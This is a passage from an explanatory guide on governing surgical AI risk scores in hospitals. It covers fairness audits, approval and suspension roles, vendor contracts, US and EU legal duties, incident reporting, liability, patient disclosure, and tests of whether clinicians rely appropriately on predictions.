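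A **cap** limits how far a score can move someone. Surgeons first group patients by clinical urgency, and within each group patients wait in the order they joined the list. A tested score for harm from waiting can bring a patient forward by up to four weeks, but these moves can delay no patient by more than two weeks in total. The cap protects the 50-year-old with the painful hip, but it also limits the benefit of an accurate score. It doesn't apply when a clinician moves a patient into a more urgent group because they think she can't wait.

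Patients also need a way to **appeal**. PSC Support argues that an appeal can work only if the patient can see and understand her score. So when a forecast affects a patient's date, the hospital tells her in the booking letter, names the forecast and says whom to phone. A clinician who wasn't involved in setting the date replies within five working days and can change it. Confident patients with time to spare will probably appeal more than others, so staff can also appeal on a patient's behalf, and the hospital checks who uses the process.

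### A small audit with numbers

Once a year the hospital compares refusals, postponements and waits between groups of patients. It counts from the referral, so the figures include patients it turned away. This year it looks at patients whose first language is not the local one. The last column shows how many of them would have been refused or postponed if the hospital had treated them at the same rate as everybody else.

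| Event | First language not the local one | Everyone else | Expected at everyone else's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused surgery after referral | 40 of 540 (7.4%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 27 |
| Postponed, operation under three hours | 18 of 300 (6%) | 456 of 7,600 (6%) | 18 |
| Postponed, operation of three hours or more | 47 of 200 (23.5%) | 304 of 1,900 (16%) | 32 |
| All postponements | 65 of 500 (13%) | 760 of 9,500 (8%) | 40 |

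About 40 postponements were expected, and chance would usually produce between 28 and 52, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the actual 65. These patients have more long operations, which the office postpones more often for everyone. If the office had treated them like other patients with operations of the same length, it would have postponed 50 of their operations. Having more long operations therefore explains 10 of the 25 extra postponements. The other 15 were all postponements of long operations.

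An analyst reads the 47 records and finds that schedulers had been adding 45 minutes to the forecast whenever a patient needed an interpreter. The interpreter was there for a conversation held outside the theatre before the anaesthetic, so the operation itself took no longer. With the added 45 minutes, long operations no longer fitted into the day's schedule. The office stops adding the extra time and books interpreters separately.

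The 10 postponements that come from the mix of operations may also be unfair, even though the office applied the same rule to everyone. The rule falls more heavily on a group that has more long operations, perhaps because its members reach a surgeon later. The hospital opens two extended theatre sessions a month for long operations.

The refusals should be reviewed separately. Chance would usually produce between 17 and 37, so 40 is suspicious but less clear-cut, particularly if the hospital has compared many groups. Two surgeons read the 40 records and 40 from other patients, without knowing which group each patient belongs to. If they would have offered surgery to more of the first 40 than of the other 40, the hospital contacts those patients and offers them a new appointment with an interpreter.

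Finally, the analyst compares waiting times from referral to operation. An average can hide a few very long waits, so she also counts the patients in each group who waited more than six months. She counts postponements again after six months, when about 250 more patients from the group will have had surgery. If the office postponed these patients at the same rate as everyone else, it would postpone about 20 of them, but chance could easily make that 12 or 28, so one good half-year won't prove that the problem has gone.

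## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

The analyst who found schedulers adding 45 minutes for patients with interpreters lacked the authority to stop the practice, so someone in charge of the scheduling office had to do it. In many hospitals that person would be hard to identify, because several bodies often share responsibility for the same model. Before launching a model, a hospital should decide who approves it, who can suspend it, who investigates harm and what to report to the board. The hospital can make most of these decisions itself, but the law sets some limits.

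### Who approves, suspends and investigates

Hospitals should require more senior approval for AI tools whose predictions could do more harm. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026) proposes such a scheme for hospital boards. The chief information or technology officer approves low-risk operational software. Clinical decision support needs a senior doctor's endorsement and the chief executive's approval. The board votes only on agentic AI, which carries out several steps of a task without a person starting each one.

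Watts and colleagues treat surgical scheduling and bed allocation as operational uses of AI that carry less risk than clinical ones. That seems to understate the risk of scheduling software, because a forecast of operating time can lead an office to postpone a cancer operation by five weeks. The fictional hospital therefore classifies each prediction by the worst harm its use could cause a patient. The head of IT can approve a forecast that only sets start times within a day. The clinical committee that approved the complication score reviews any forecast that could change the day of a patient's operation.

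Suspending a model should take fewer people than approving it. The named owner can therefore act alone to suspend the complication score but needs the committee's agreement to restart it. A needless suspension does little harm, whereas waiting for the committee to meet would leave wrong scores on patients' charts.

When a patient is harmed, the hospital's patient safety team can lead the investigation, with the owner as a witness. The owner should not lead it, because someone who chose the 20% threshold has a reason to conclude that it was sound.

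Watts and colleagues recommend that the board receive a report from executives twice a year, an annual report on performance and compliance, and notice of serious incidents within 48 hours. The fictional hospital's half-yearly report lists every model with its owner, the date and result of its last local test, and any suspensions. It also gives the number of flagged patients whom surgeons refused, the differences between patient groups, and the staff hours that reviews took. The board doesn't need to read AUROCs, but if the anaesthetists completed only 60% of reviews on time, it has to decide whether to pay for more hours or flag fewer patients.

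### A large system and a small hospital

A single hospital that performs 1,000 operations a year has the same tasks as a system of eight hospitals, but it has to give several of them to one person.

| Task | System of eight hospitals | Small hospital without data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a model and its use statement | A central committee of clinicians, nurses, analysts, IT and legal staff, and patients; each hospital then names its own owner | The medical director, after advice from the lead anaesthetist and the quality manager |
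| Test it | The system's analysts, separately for each hospital | An outside analyst, paid for about ten days a year |
| Suspend it | The local owner at one hospital; the chief medical officer at all eight | The lead anaesthetist or the quality manager, either of them alone |
| Restart it | The central committee, after a new test | The medical director, after the outside analyst's advice |
| Investigate harm | The patient safety department, led by someone from another hospital | The quality manager, with a reviewer from a neighbouring hospital |
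| Inform the board | The chief medical officer | The medical director |

The main danger in a large hospital system is that a central test can hide a failure at one hospital. If the score works at seven hospitals and fails at the eighth, the combined figures may still look good. Each hospital therefore needs its own results and a person responsible for the score who can switch it off there without asking the other seven.

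Staff at the small hospital may not have time to check its models. It should run only as many as they can check, perhaps one or two, and have the IT contractor switch off the rest. Because the hospital has only 100 major complications a year, it needs at least a full year of records for each test. Between tests, the quality manager can spend two hours a month counting flags and blank inputs and reading ten charts.

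*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, the SAGES white paper, acknowledges that many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to oversee AI on their own. It recommends working with specialty societies, among other measures, because their shared databases could help detect a decline in a model's performance. If the small hospital cannot get such help, it should keep to the anaesthetists' rule based on general health and type of operation. On the fictional hospital's figures, the model would find about five more patients with complications per 1,000 operations than that rule. Losing that benefit matters, but the hospital might not get it from an unchecked model anyway.

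### What a purchase contract should secure

Federal rules have given US hospitals some help in getting information from vendors. The earlier rule required developers of certified health record software to let selected users see how a predictive tool should be used, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintained it, Healthcare Dive reported when the government finalised the rule.

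Those requirements end on December 28, 2026, when a rule known as HTI-5 takes effect. The federal health technology office, which has gone back to its old name of ONC, published the rule on October 28, 2026. The rule removes the duties to support and give access to this information and to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

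ONC relies partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is weak evidence that hospitals don't need it, because the most likely reader was always the committee choosing the model, not a surgeon with a patient in the room. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

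Developers may still supply the information voluntarily. But The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their software agreements, since many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts. For a surgical model, the fictional hospital asks for these terms:

| Subject | What the contract says |
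|---|---|
| Performance data | Before purchase and every year, the vendor supplies the model's calibration, the share of flags that were correct, results by patient group and procedure, its inputs, the exact outcome it predicts, and uses the vendor advises against |
| Updates | The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its inputs or its handling of blanks; the hospital may keep the old version until it has tested the new one; urgent safety fixes can go in at once, with notice the same day |
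| Logs | The hospital can export every score with its time, inputs and model version, and a record of who opened it, for at least as long as a patient could bring a claim |
| Testing | The hospital may test the model on its own records, run it silently and share the results with other hospitals |
| Stopping | The hospital may switch the model off at any time without a penalty, and the fee stops after 30 days |
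| Faults elsewhere | The vendor reports within two working days any serious fault that another customer finds |
| Patient data | The vendor uses data only for listed purposes and does not try to re-identify patients |

The terms depend on one another. The right to test is of little use without logs, because the analyst needs them to reconstruct what a surgeon saw. Without notice of updates, a hospital can spend four months testing a version that the vendor replaces the following week.

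Vendors may also use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to pass their legal risk to the hospital, as the SAGES white paper points out. The hospital's lawyer should look especially for a clause that makes the hospital pay for harm caused by the vendor's design faults.

A small hospital can't dictate terms to the company that supplies its entire record system, but it can ask at renewal, when the vendor has most to lose, and join other customers in asking for the same clauses. If the vendor refuses to provide logs or to let the hospital switch the score off, the hospital can leave the score disabled and keep the record system.

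### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

Hospitals that want a more general framework can use the guidance that two US organisations, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), issued together on September 17, 2025. The Joint Commission sets standards for hospitals and accredits them, and CHAI is a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI in health care. They announced their partnership in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025).

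Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* summarises the guidance's seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance covers scheduling and billing tools as well as clinical ones. It also supports several of the contract terms above. Hospitals should ask vendors for evidence of validation and, where possible, for help testing their tools on a representative local sample, and keep the right to audit vendors.

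The guidance is broad, and CHAI followed it in 2026 with more detailed playbooks. They cover eight elements, including the staff and money needed for oversight, managing a tool from purchase to retirement, and supervising outside suppliers. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop the playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

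On June 1, 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, transparency, and training. Hospitals can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

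The certification assesses a hospital's governance and does not certify products. Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) add that it does not evaluate whether a particular use of AI is appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore still use a complication score that reports twice each patient's actual risk, although its monitoring should find the fault sooner. If a vendor advertises that certified hospitals use its software, the administrator still has to ask for the calibration results.

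Preparing for certification may be worthwhile for a hospital that has no committee, no list of models and no deadline for creating them. The programme is only months old, so nobody can yet know whether certified hospitals harm fewer patients. A hospital with little money should pay for the local test of its surgical score before paying for a certificate.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

An AI-related incident is an event in which a prediction, or the way staff used it, contributed to harm. A near miss is an event in which either could have contributed to harm but didn't. Suppose a nurse at the fictional hospital notices another patient's score of 6% on a man's chart and corrects it before anyone cancels his review. He is unharmed, but the same fault may have put wrong scores on other charts that day.

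Ordinary incident forms rarely record what an investigator needs. The fictional hospital adds fields for the model's name and version, the score on the screen, the time, who saw the score and what they did next. The IT team saves the logs the same day, because rerunning the model a month later may include late blood results and give a different score from the one the surgeon saw.

Staff will tend to miss incidents that involve a falsely low score, because they see no flag that they could report as wrong. The hospital therefore adds a question to its review of every death within 30 days of surgery, asking whether the patient had a score and whether it affected the care. If 80 patients a year die and each check takes five minutes, the checks take less than seven hours a year. A low score doesn't by itself show an error, since low-risk patients sometimes die and many of the patients reviewed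 will have had low scores. The reviewer looks for wrong inputs and for doctors who took the missing flag as reassurance.

When a report arrives, the process runs as follows:

1. The owner decides the same day whether to suspend the model.
2. The patient safety team looks for other patients with the same fault and makes sure that each has a clinical review.
3. The hospital tells the vendor, and tells any patient who came to harm what happened.
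4. If someone died or suffered serious harm, the chief medical officer informs the board within 48 hours.
5. The investigator establishes whether the model was wrong, staff used it for a forbidden decision, or a clinician had reason to doubt it and didn't.

The Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage hospitals to report problems with AI tools, without patients' names, to independent bodies such as Patient Safety Organizations. Their examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp decline in performance after an update. If an update produces one strange score a year in each of 200 hospitals, every hospital will probably dismiss its own case, but an organisation that receives all 200 reports can see the pattern.

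This sharing is voluntary, but if the model is legally a medical device, US regulations require a hospital to report certain harms within ten working days. The hospital must report a death that the device may have caused to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a serious injury to the manufacturer. To meet the deadline, the patient safety team needs to know in advance which of its models are devices.

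### Who may be liable when a patient comes to harm

Courts have decided few cases about AI in surgery, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary malpractice law. A surgeon is negligent if their care falls below what a reasonably competent surgeon would have provided in similar circumstances and harms the patient. The SAGES white paper explains that hospitals and developers can also be liable.

Suppose that after a vendor's update, the complication score treats a missing kidney result as normal. A patient with failing kidneys scores 14% and gets no flag. The kidney result arrives the next day, but her surgeon never opens it. He books an ordinary ward bed, and she dies of a complication that an anaesthetist's review might have prevented.

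The **developer** may be liable for designing the update badly, testing it too little or failing to warn customers about it. The **hospital** may be liable for installing an update without testing it, or for leaving a model in use after its performance declined. The **surgeon** may be liable for not reading the kidney result, which a careful colleague would have read regardless of the score. A court could find all three at fault, and the contract between the developer and the hospital may affect which of them finally pays.

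Surgeons can get into legal trouble by following a prediction. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, on the grounds that a physician must verify critical information independently. Citing the computer's 14% prediction would therefore be a poor defence for the surgeon in the example.

Rejecting a prediction carries a risk too. If the surgeon dismisses an accurate score of 35% without checking the blood results behind it, the patient's lawyer will ask why. The white paper cites a survey in which the public judged short, imaginary cases. Clinicians who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame after a bad outcome. The survey is only a rough guide to what a jury would do after hearing expert witnesses, and it doesn't change the legal standard.

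Whether surgeons follow the score or reject it, their best protection is a good clinical reason, written down at the time. The specific reason that the hospital already requires for cancelling a review explains a rejected flag far better than the surgeon's memory of the case three years later. An administrator who tells surgeons that they are always legally safe if they follow the score, or always safe if they ignore it, is giving bad legal advice and encouraging misuse.

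A hospital's own rules can be used against it in court. If it promises reviews within five working days but completes only half of them on time, a patient's lawyer can cite the promise as evidence of what the hospital considered safe. Setting deadlines that staff can meet reduces this risk. Having no rules would not protect the hospital, because it can also be sued for negligence if it has no oversight.

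The SAGES white paper proposes that hospitals credential surgeons to use particular AI tools, as they do for some procedures. This makes sense for a system that guides an incision. Formally certifying every surgeon to use a risk score that only triggers a review would probably take more effort than the added safety justifies. The hospital could instead credential the few anaesthetists who carry out the reviews.

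### Telling patients that a prediction was used

One reason to tell patients about a model is their right to understand a decision about their own body. A patient who knows that a score affected her care can ask what it was based on, and she may be the only person who can spot a wrong entry. The 81-year-old with colon cancer could have told the clinic that her heart scan was normal. If patients learn about a model only after something has gone wrong, they may also lose trust in the surgeon and the hospital.

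There are practical objections to notifying patients about the use of AI. Patients already receive more information before surgery than most can remember. Many know AI mainly from films and the news, so the word may make them expect a perfect answer or fear that a machine is making the decisions. Hospitals have used risk formulas for decades without a special notice, and it is hard to see why a neural network needs one if a logistic regression with the same role doesn't. A notice can also work against patients if the hospital later treats their signature as proof that they accepted the model's faults.

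These objections are stronger against a sentence about AI in the admission papers than against a short explanation given when the score matters. Few people read the admission papers, and the sentence doesn't say what the software did. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling patients when AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent where appropriate. Hackensack Meridian Health tells patients that they can ask how AI supports their care, but this helps only patients who suspect that AI is involved.

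The fictional hospital lists its models on its website and explains the score in person to every flagged patient. The anaesthetist might say, "A computer program compared your records with those of past patients and put your risk above average. That is why I'm seeing you today. It doesn't decide whether you have the operation." The explanation takes about 15 seconds and mentions the program without dwelling on it.

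The anaesthetist then reads out the facts that contributed most to the score and asks the patient whether they are right. A patient who doesn't want the hospital to use the score can have the same review under the older rule. The hospital doesn't use a separate consent form, because the patient is consenting to the operation and the score's only effect is an extra review. The hospital would need to reconsider this if a model started to influence which operation a surgeon recommends.

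### What US law requires in late 2026

The measures that apply to surgical predictions differ in whom they bind:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on patient care decision support tools | Hospitals that receive federal health funds | Binding |
| Federal law on medical devices | Mainly developers, with some reporting duties for hospitals | Binding; FDA's guidance on it is not |
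| Transparency rules for predictive tools in health records | Developers of certified record software | End on December 28, 2026 |
| State laws on AI in health care | Varies by state | Binding where they apply |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, playbooks and certification | Nobody | Voluntary |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to tools that support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts. Since May 1, 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The main guide for hospitals is a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial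 Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025).

The fictional hospital's complication score uses age, so it falls under this duty. The office expects to scrutinize age less than race, because age more often has a sound clinical purpose. Race can also enter a score indirectly. An older formula for kidney function gives different results for patients recorded as Black, and its use led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for these patients. If a hospital's laboratory still uses that formula, race affects any surgical score that includes its result, even if the vendor doesn't list race as an input.

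The office considers a hospital's size when judging what is reasonable, and expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small provider. It may also consider whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, which gives administrators a legal reason to prevent misuse. One of the letter's examples is a triage flowchart that screens out disabled people without assessing them individually. Refusing surgery to everyone with a score above 20% could similarly exclude patients whose disability raises their score.

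The rule's definition excludes scheduling tools unrelated to clinical decisions, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. The definition probably covers a model that ranks patients by the harm of waiting, but not software that sets cleaning times between operations. The wider ban on discrimination still applies to how the hospital treats its patients, so the exception would not necessarily excuse an office that kept postponing operations for patients who need interpreters.

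In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS, the federal health department, confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections the ruling did not affect, including those for race, national origin, age and disability.

The FDA regulates some predictive software as a medical device. Congress exempted software that meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information about the patient, it supports a clinician's decision, and it lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. The Hypotension Prediction Index fails the first condition because it analyses a pressure signal. A complication score based on age, diagnoses and blood results meets the first condition but may fail the fourth if it uses a neural network, because a surgeon may not be able to review how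 the network combined those inputs.

In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA deleted its 2022 statement that software giving a risk score did not meet the third condition. Under the new guidance, FDA may also choose not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, though it can withdraw this leniency later. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a risk score is no longer strictly excluded from this leniency.

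JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes how the agency also removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of whether software merely supports a clinician. The experiments with wrong advice give hospitals good reason to keep considering both. Still, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), many of the old policies remain and the revision is not a fundamental shift.

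A vendor may now be able to sell a surgical risk score without FDA review, but a lawful exemption does not show that the score is accurate. The hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether its product is a device and, if not, which exemption or policy it relies on.

**State laws** add other duties. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in a health care service or treatment. Except in an emergency, they must do so by the day the treatment starts. Another Texas law requires practitioners to disclose their use of AI for diagnosis, which includes treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. California's AB 3030 covers only clinical messages to patients that were written by generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a complication score that only the surgeon sees. California also requires a licensed clinician, not an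 algorithm alone, to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. A hospital system that works in several states needs a lawyer to check each state's laws, and may find it simpler to follow the strictest disclosure rule everywhere.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most surgical risk models will fall into that category because of medical device law. Software that predicts a patient's outcome to guide treatment usually counts as a medical device, and if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, its AI is high-risk. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk in their own right, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services.

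A forecast of operating time used only for scheduling would probably not be high-risk. A points score that a surgeon adds up by hand would probably not count as AI, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys a complication score on a five-year contract in late 2026 will still be using it when the duties begin, so the contract should require the vendor to comply by then.

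A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer". Article 26 requires it to:

- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities if it may be dangerous;
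- report serious incidents;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The first of these duties would make some forms of misapplication illegal. For example, a hospital would breach it by using a score to refuse operations when the developer's instructions limit the score to planning preparation before surgery.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A hospital could buy such software and still fail to provide real oversight, for example by giving an anaesthetist two minutes for a review that takes 20. The Act requires hospitals to give the people overseeing the system authority and support as well as training, so hospitals need adequate staffing to comply.

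Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the directly listed uses helps to make decisions about them. This duty does not cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Emergency patients might therefore have a right to be told about a triage model, but this provision gives patients awaiting planned surgery no such right for a complication score.

A European hospital that substantially changes a high-risk AI system can take on the developer's much heavier duties. Whether recalibrating a score to local patients counts as a substantial change may depend on what the developer foresaw and documented. Before its analyst adjusts anything, the hospital should ask the vendor to include local recalibration in the approved design.

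Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. A program that cancelled every operation with a score above 20%, with no clinician involved, could breach it.

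## Testing whether the safeguards work

To find out whether a safeguard changes clinicians' decisions, a hospital has to compare decisions made with and without it. A hospital can meet its legal duties, write a use statement for every model and record every override without learning whether any of these steps changes decisions. It can make the comparison quickly on test cases and more slowly, with larger numbers, on real patients.

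### What policies, training records and override rates leave out

A hospital can't tell whether its safeguards work from a policy that states what staff should do or a record of who attended training. The physicians in Pakistan who lost marks when ChatGPT's advice was wrong had all completed 20 hours of training.

The override rate shows how often consultants cancel the reviews that flags trigger, but not whether they have good reason to. Suppose consultants at the fictional hospital cancel 150 of the 1,500 reviews triggered in a year, a rate of 10%. About 30% of flagged patients have a major complication, compared with about 6.5% of patients without a flag. If the consultants cancelled reviews only where bad data had inflated the score, about 10 of the 150 patients would have a major complication. If they cancelled at random because the clinic was running late, about 45 would. The override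 rate would be 10% in both cases. A fall in the rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the data have improved or that consultants have stopped checking.

Asking clinicians whether they trust the model doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Strong and colleagues found 57 studies of AI in healthcare that measured trust, and 41 of them relied on self-reports. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

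### Comparing judgements before and after a prediction

Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is sound and setting it aside when it is faulty. To measure it, a tester needs to know three things about each case: the clinician's first judgement, the prediction, and the clinician's final judgement. If the judgement is simply whether a patient needs a review, the informative cases are those in which the first judgement and the prediction point different ways:

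| First judgement | Prediction | Final judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faulty | Wrong | Harmful switch (over-reliance) |
| Correct | Faulty | Correct | The clinician rightly keeps her view |
| Wrong | Sound | Correct | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Sound | Wrong | Under-reliance |

When the first judgement and the prediction agree, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the model or on herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave those cases out. Their measures lead to two rates:

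harmful switch rate = harmful switches / cases with a correct first judgement and a faulty prediction

helpful switch rate = helpful switches / cases with a wrong first judgement and a sound prediction

The helpful switch rate is called "relative AI reliance", and one minus the harmful switch rate is called "relative self-reliance". A perfect clinician would have a helpful rate of 100% and a harmful rate of 0%, but nobody is likely to achieve that.

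Simpler measures don't separate helpful switches from harmful ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer, so it rises by the same amount for either kind of switch. Agreement has the same problem. In Periop ORACLE, clinicians moved closer to a model without clearly predicting better. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied considerably. The AI influenced X-ray readings most, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended to keep their first view.

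Explanations can help people accept correct AI advice without helping them reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised helpful switches from 30% to 39%, while harmful switches stayed about the same (28% and 31%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples led to more helpful switches than explanations that listed features, but people resisted wrong advice less often with examples than with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points overall. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so a hospital that looked only at the overall figure might mistakenly adopt those explanations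 as a defence against faulty scores.

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or crowd workers rather than experts. The measures are still useful in a hospital, but the percentages need to come from its own surgeons and anaesthetists.

If clinicians give a percentage instead of a yes or no, the tester can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's:

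weight of advice = change in the clinician's estimate / gap between the prediction and the first estimate

An anaesthetist who first estimates a risk of 10%, sees a score of 30% and revises the estimate to 25% has moved 15 of a possible 20 points, a weight of 0.75. That weight may be sensible if the score is sound, but it should be zero if the score belongs to another patient, so the tester has to report the weights for sound and faulty predictions separately here too.

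### Test cases with known faults

A patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the prediction was faulty, because about eight in 100 patients with an accurate risk score of 8% will still have a major complication. A tester who used those eight charts as examples of the model's errors would mark down clinicians for reasonably accepting the scores.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether the advice proved correct. Suppose an anaesthetist gets a certain kind of case right six times in ten and a model gets it right nine times in ten. If she has no other information, following the model is the better choice, even in cases where it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it.

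A seeded case meets this objection if it contains a fault that a careful clinician could find. The tester takes an old record, removes the patient's identity and alters something that the model used or should have used. For the fictional hospital, four such cases might be:

| Fault | Evidence in the record | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model used another patient's normal kidney result and gave a score of 11% | The patient's own result, in a letter, shows severe kidney disease | Review |
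| The model scored an oesophagectomy at 14%, although the use statement excludes this operation | The planned procedure | Review |
| The score of 7% dates from before the surgeon changed a hernia repair to a bowel resection | The date of the score and the new booking | Review |
| A diagnosis of heart failure belongs to another patient and raises the score to 24% | A normal heart scan and no history of heart disease | No review |

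Three of the four scores are too low, because that is the error that leaves a patient without a review. Three senior anaesthetists use the true record to decide the correct judgement, without seeing a score, and the hospital drops any case on which they disagree. The hospital also avoids patients whose real risk is close to the 20% threshold, since nobody can be certain that a patient at 19% doesn't need a review.

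A test case has to contain information that would let people detect the error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can detect. If the incorrect kidney test result were the only one on file, people could catch the error only by luck.

The other six cases have sound predictions, because otherwise a clinician could get full marks by rejecting every score. The hospital runs the test on a training system and never puts a false score on a real patient's chart. It tells clinicians in advance that some predictions may be faulty, shows them the answers afterwards, and keeps individual results out of their appraisals.

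Asking clinicians for a first judgement before they see the score can affect their final one, because they may defend it, just as a surgeon may defend an estimate made at booking. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step method. It also differs from practice at the fictional hospital, where the reviewing anaesthetist already knows that a patient has a flag when she opens the chart. The hospital can give a few extra clinicians the record and the score together and check whether their final judgements are about as accurate as those of clinicians who gave a first judgement without the score.

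### A simulation with 80 clinicians

The fictional hospital wants to test the amber light that appears when the complication score and SORT put a patient in very different risk groups. It randomly assigns 80 clinicians to two groups of 40, only one of which sees the light. Each clinician judges ten cases, four of them with faulty predictions. At about six minutes a case, the test takes 80 hours of clinicians' time.

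Each group makes 400 judgements, 160 with a faulty prediction and 240 with a sound one. Suppose that in both groups 120 of the 160 start with a correct judgement, and 80 of the 240 start with a wrong one. The results are:

| | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches, out of 120 | 36 (30%) | 18 (15%) |
| Helpful switches, out of 80 | 48 (60%) | 40 (50%) |
| Correct final judgements, out of 400 | 292 | 302 |

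The light prevents 18 harmful switches and costs eight helpful ones, a net gain of ten correct judgements. (The last row assumes that clinicians keep their view when the prediction agrees with it.)

The light seems to have helped clinicians choose which scores to reject, as well as making them more suspicious overall. They followed the model in 58 of 200 disagreements instead of 84. If they had only become more suspicious of every score, harmful and helpful switches would have fallen by about the same proportion, to roughly 25 and 33. Instead, there were 18 harmful switches and 40 helpful ones. Guo and colleagues separate these two effects in a similar way. The distinction matters for the remedy because clinicians who follow a model too often may need to know how accurate it is, while those who follow it in the wrong cases may need more time or a better display.

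The numbers are small, so chance could affect the results. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in harmful switches would run from about 5 to 25 percentage points. For helpful switches it would run from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 25, so the light may not have reduced them at all, or may have reduced them much more than the result suggests. The true uncertainty is larger, because each clinician contributes several judgements and everyone sees the same four faults. Drawing each person's ten cases from a pool of 30 would at least prevent one unusually obvious fault from dominating the result.

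### Why the share of faulty predictions matters

In the simulation, 40% of the predictions are faulty. In a clinic where only 10% are faulty, 1,000 decisions would include 100 faulty predictions and 900 sound ones. If the clinicians behaved as they did in the test, they would start with a correct judgement in 75 of the 100 faulty cases, and the light would prevent harmful switches in 15% of those 75, or about 11. They would start with a wrong judgement in 300 of the 900 sound cases, and the light would prevent helpful switches in 10% of those 300, or 30. The safeguard gained ten correct judgements in the test but would lose about 19 in this clinic.

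The break-even point is the share of faulty predictions, p, at which the gain and the loss are equal:

p × 18/160 = (1 − p) × 8/240

The answer is about 23% if both errors cost the same. Below that, the light does more harm than good unless harmful switches are the costlier error:

| Faulty predictions | Harmful switches prevented per 1,000 decisions | Helpful switches lost per 1,000 decisions | How many times costlier a harmful switch must be to break even |
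|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 23% | 26 | 26 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 30 | 2.7 |
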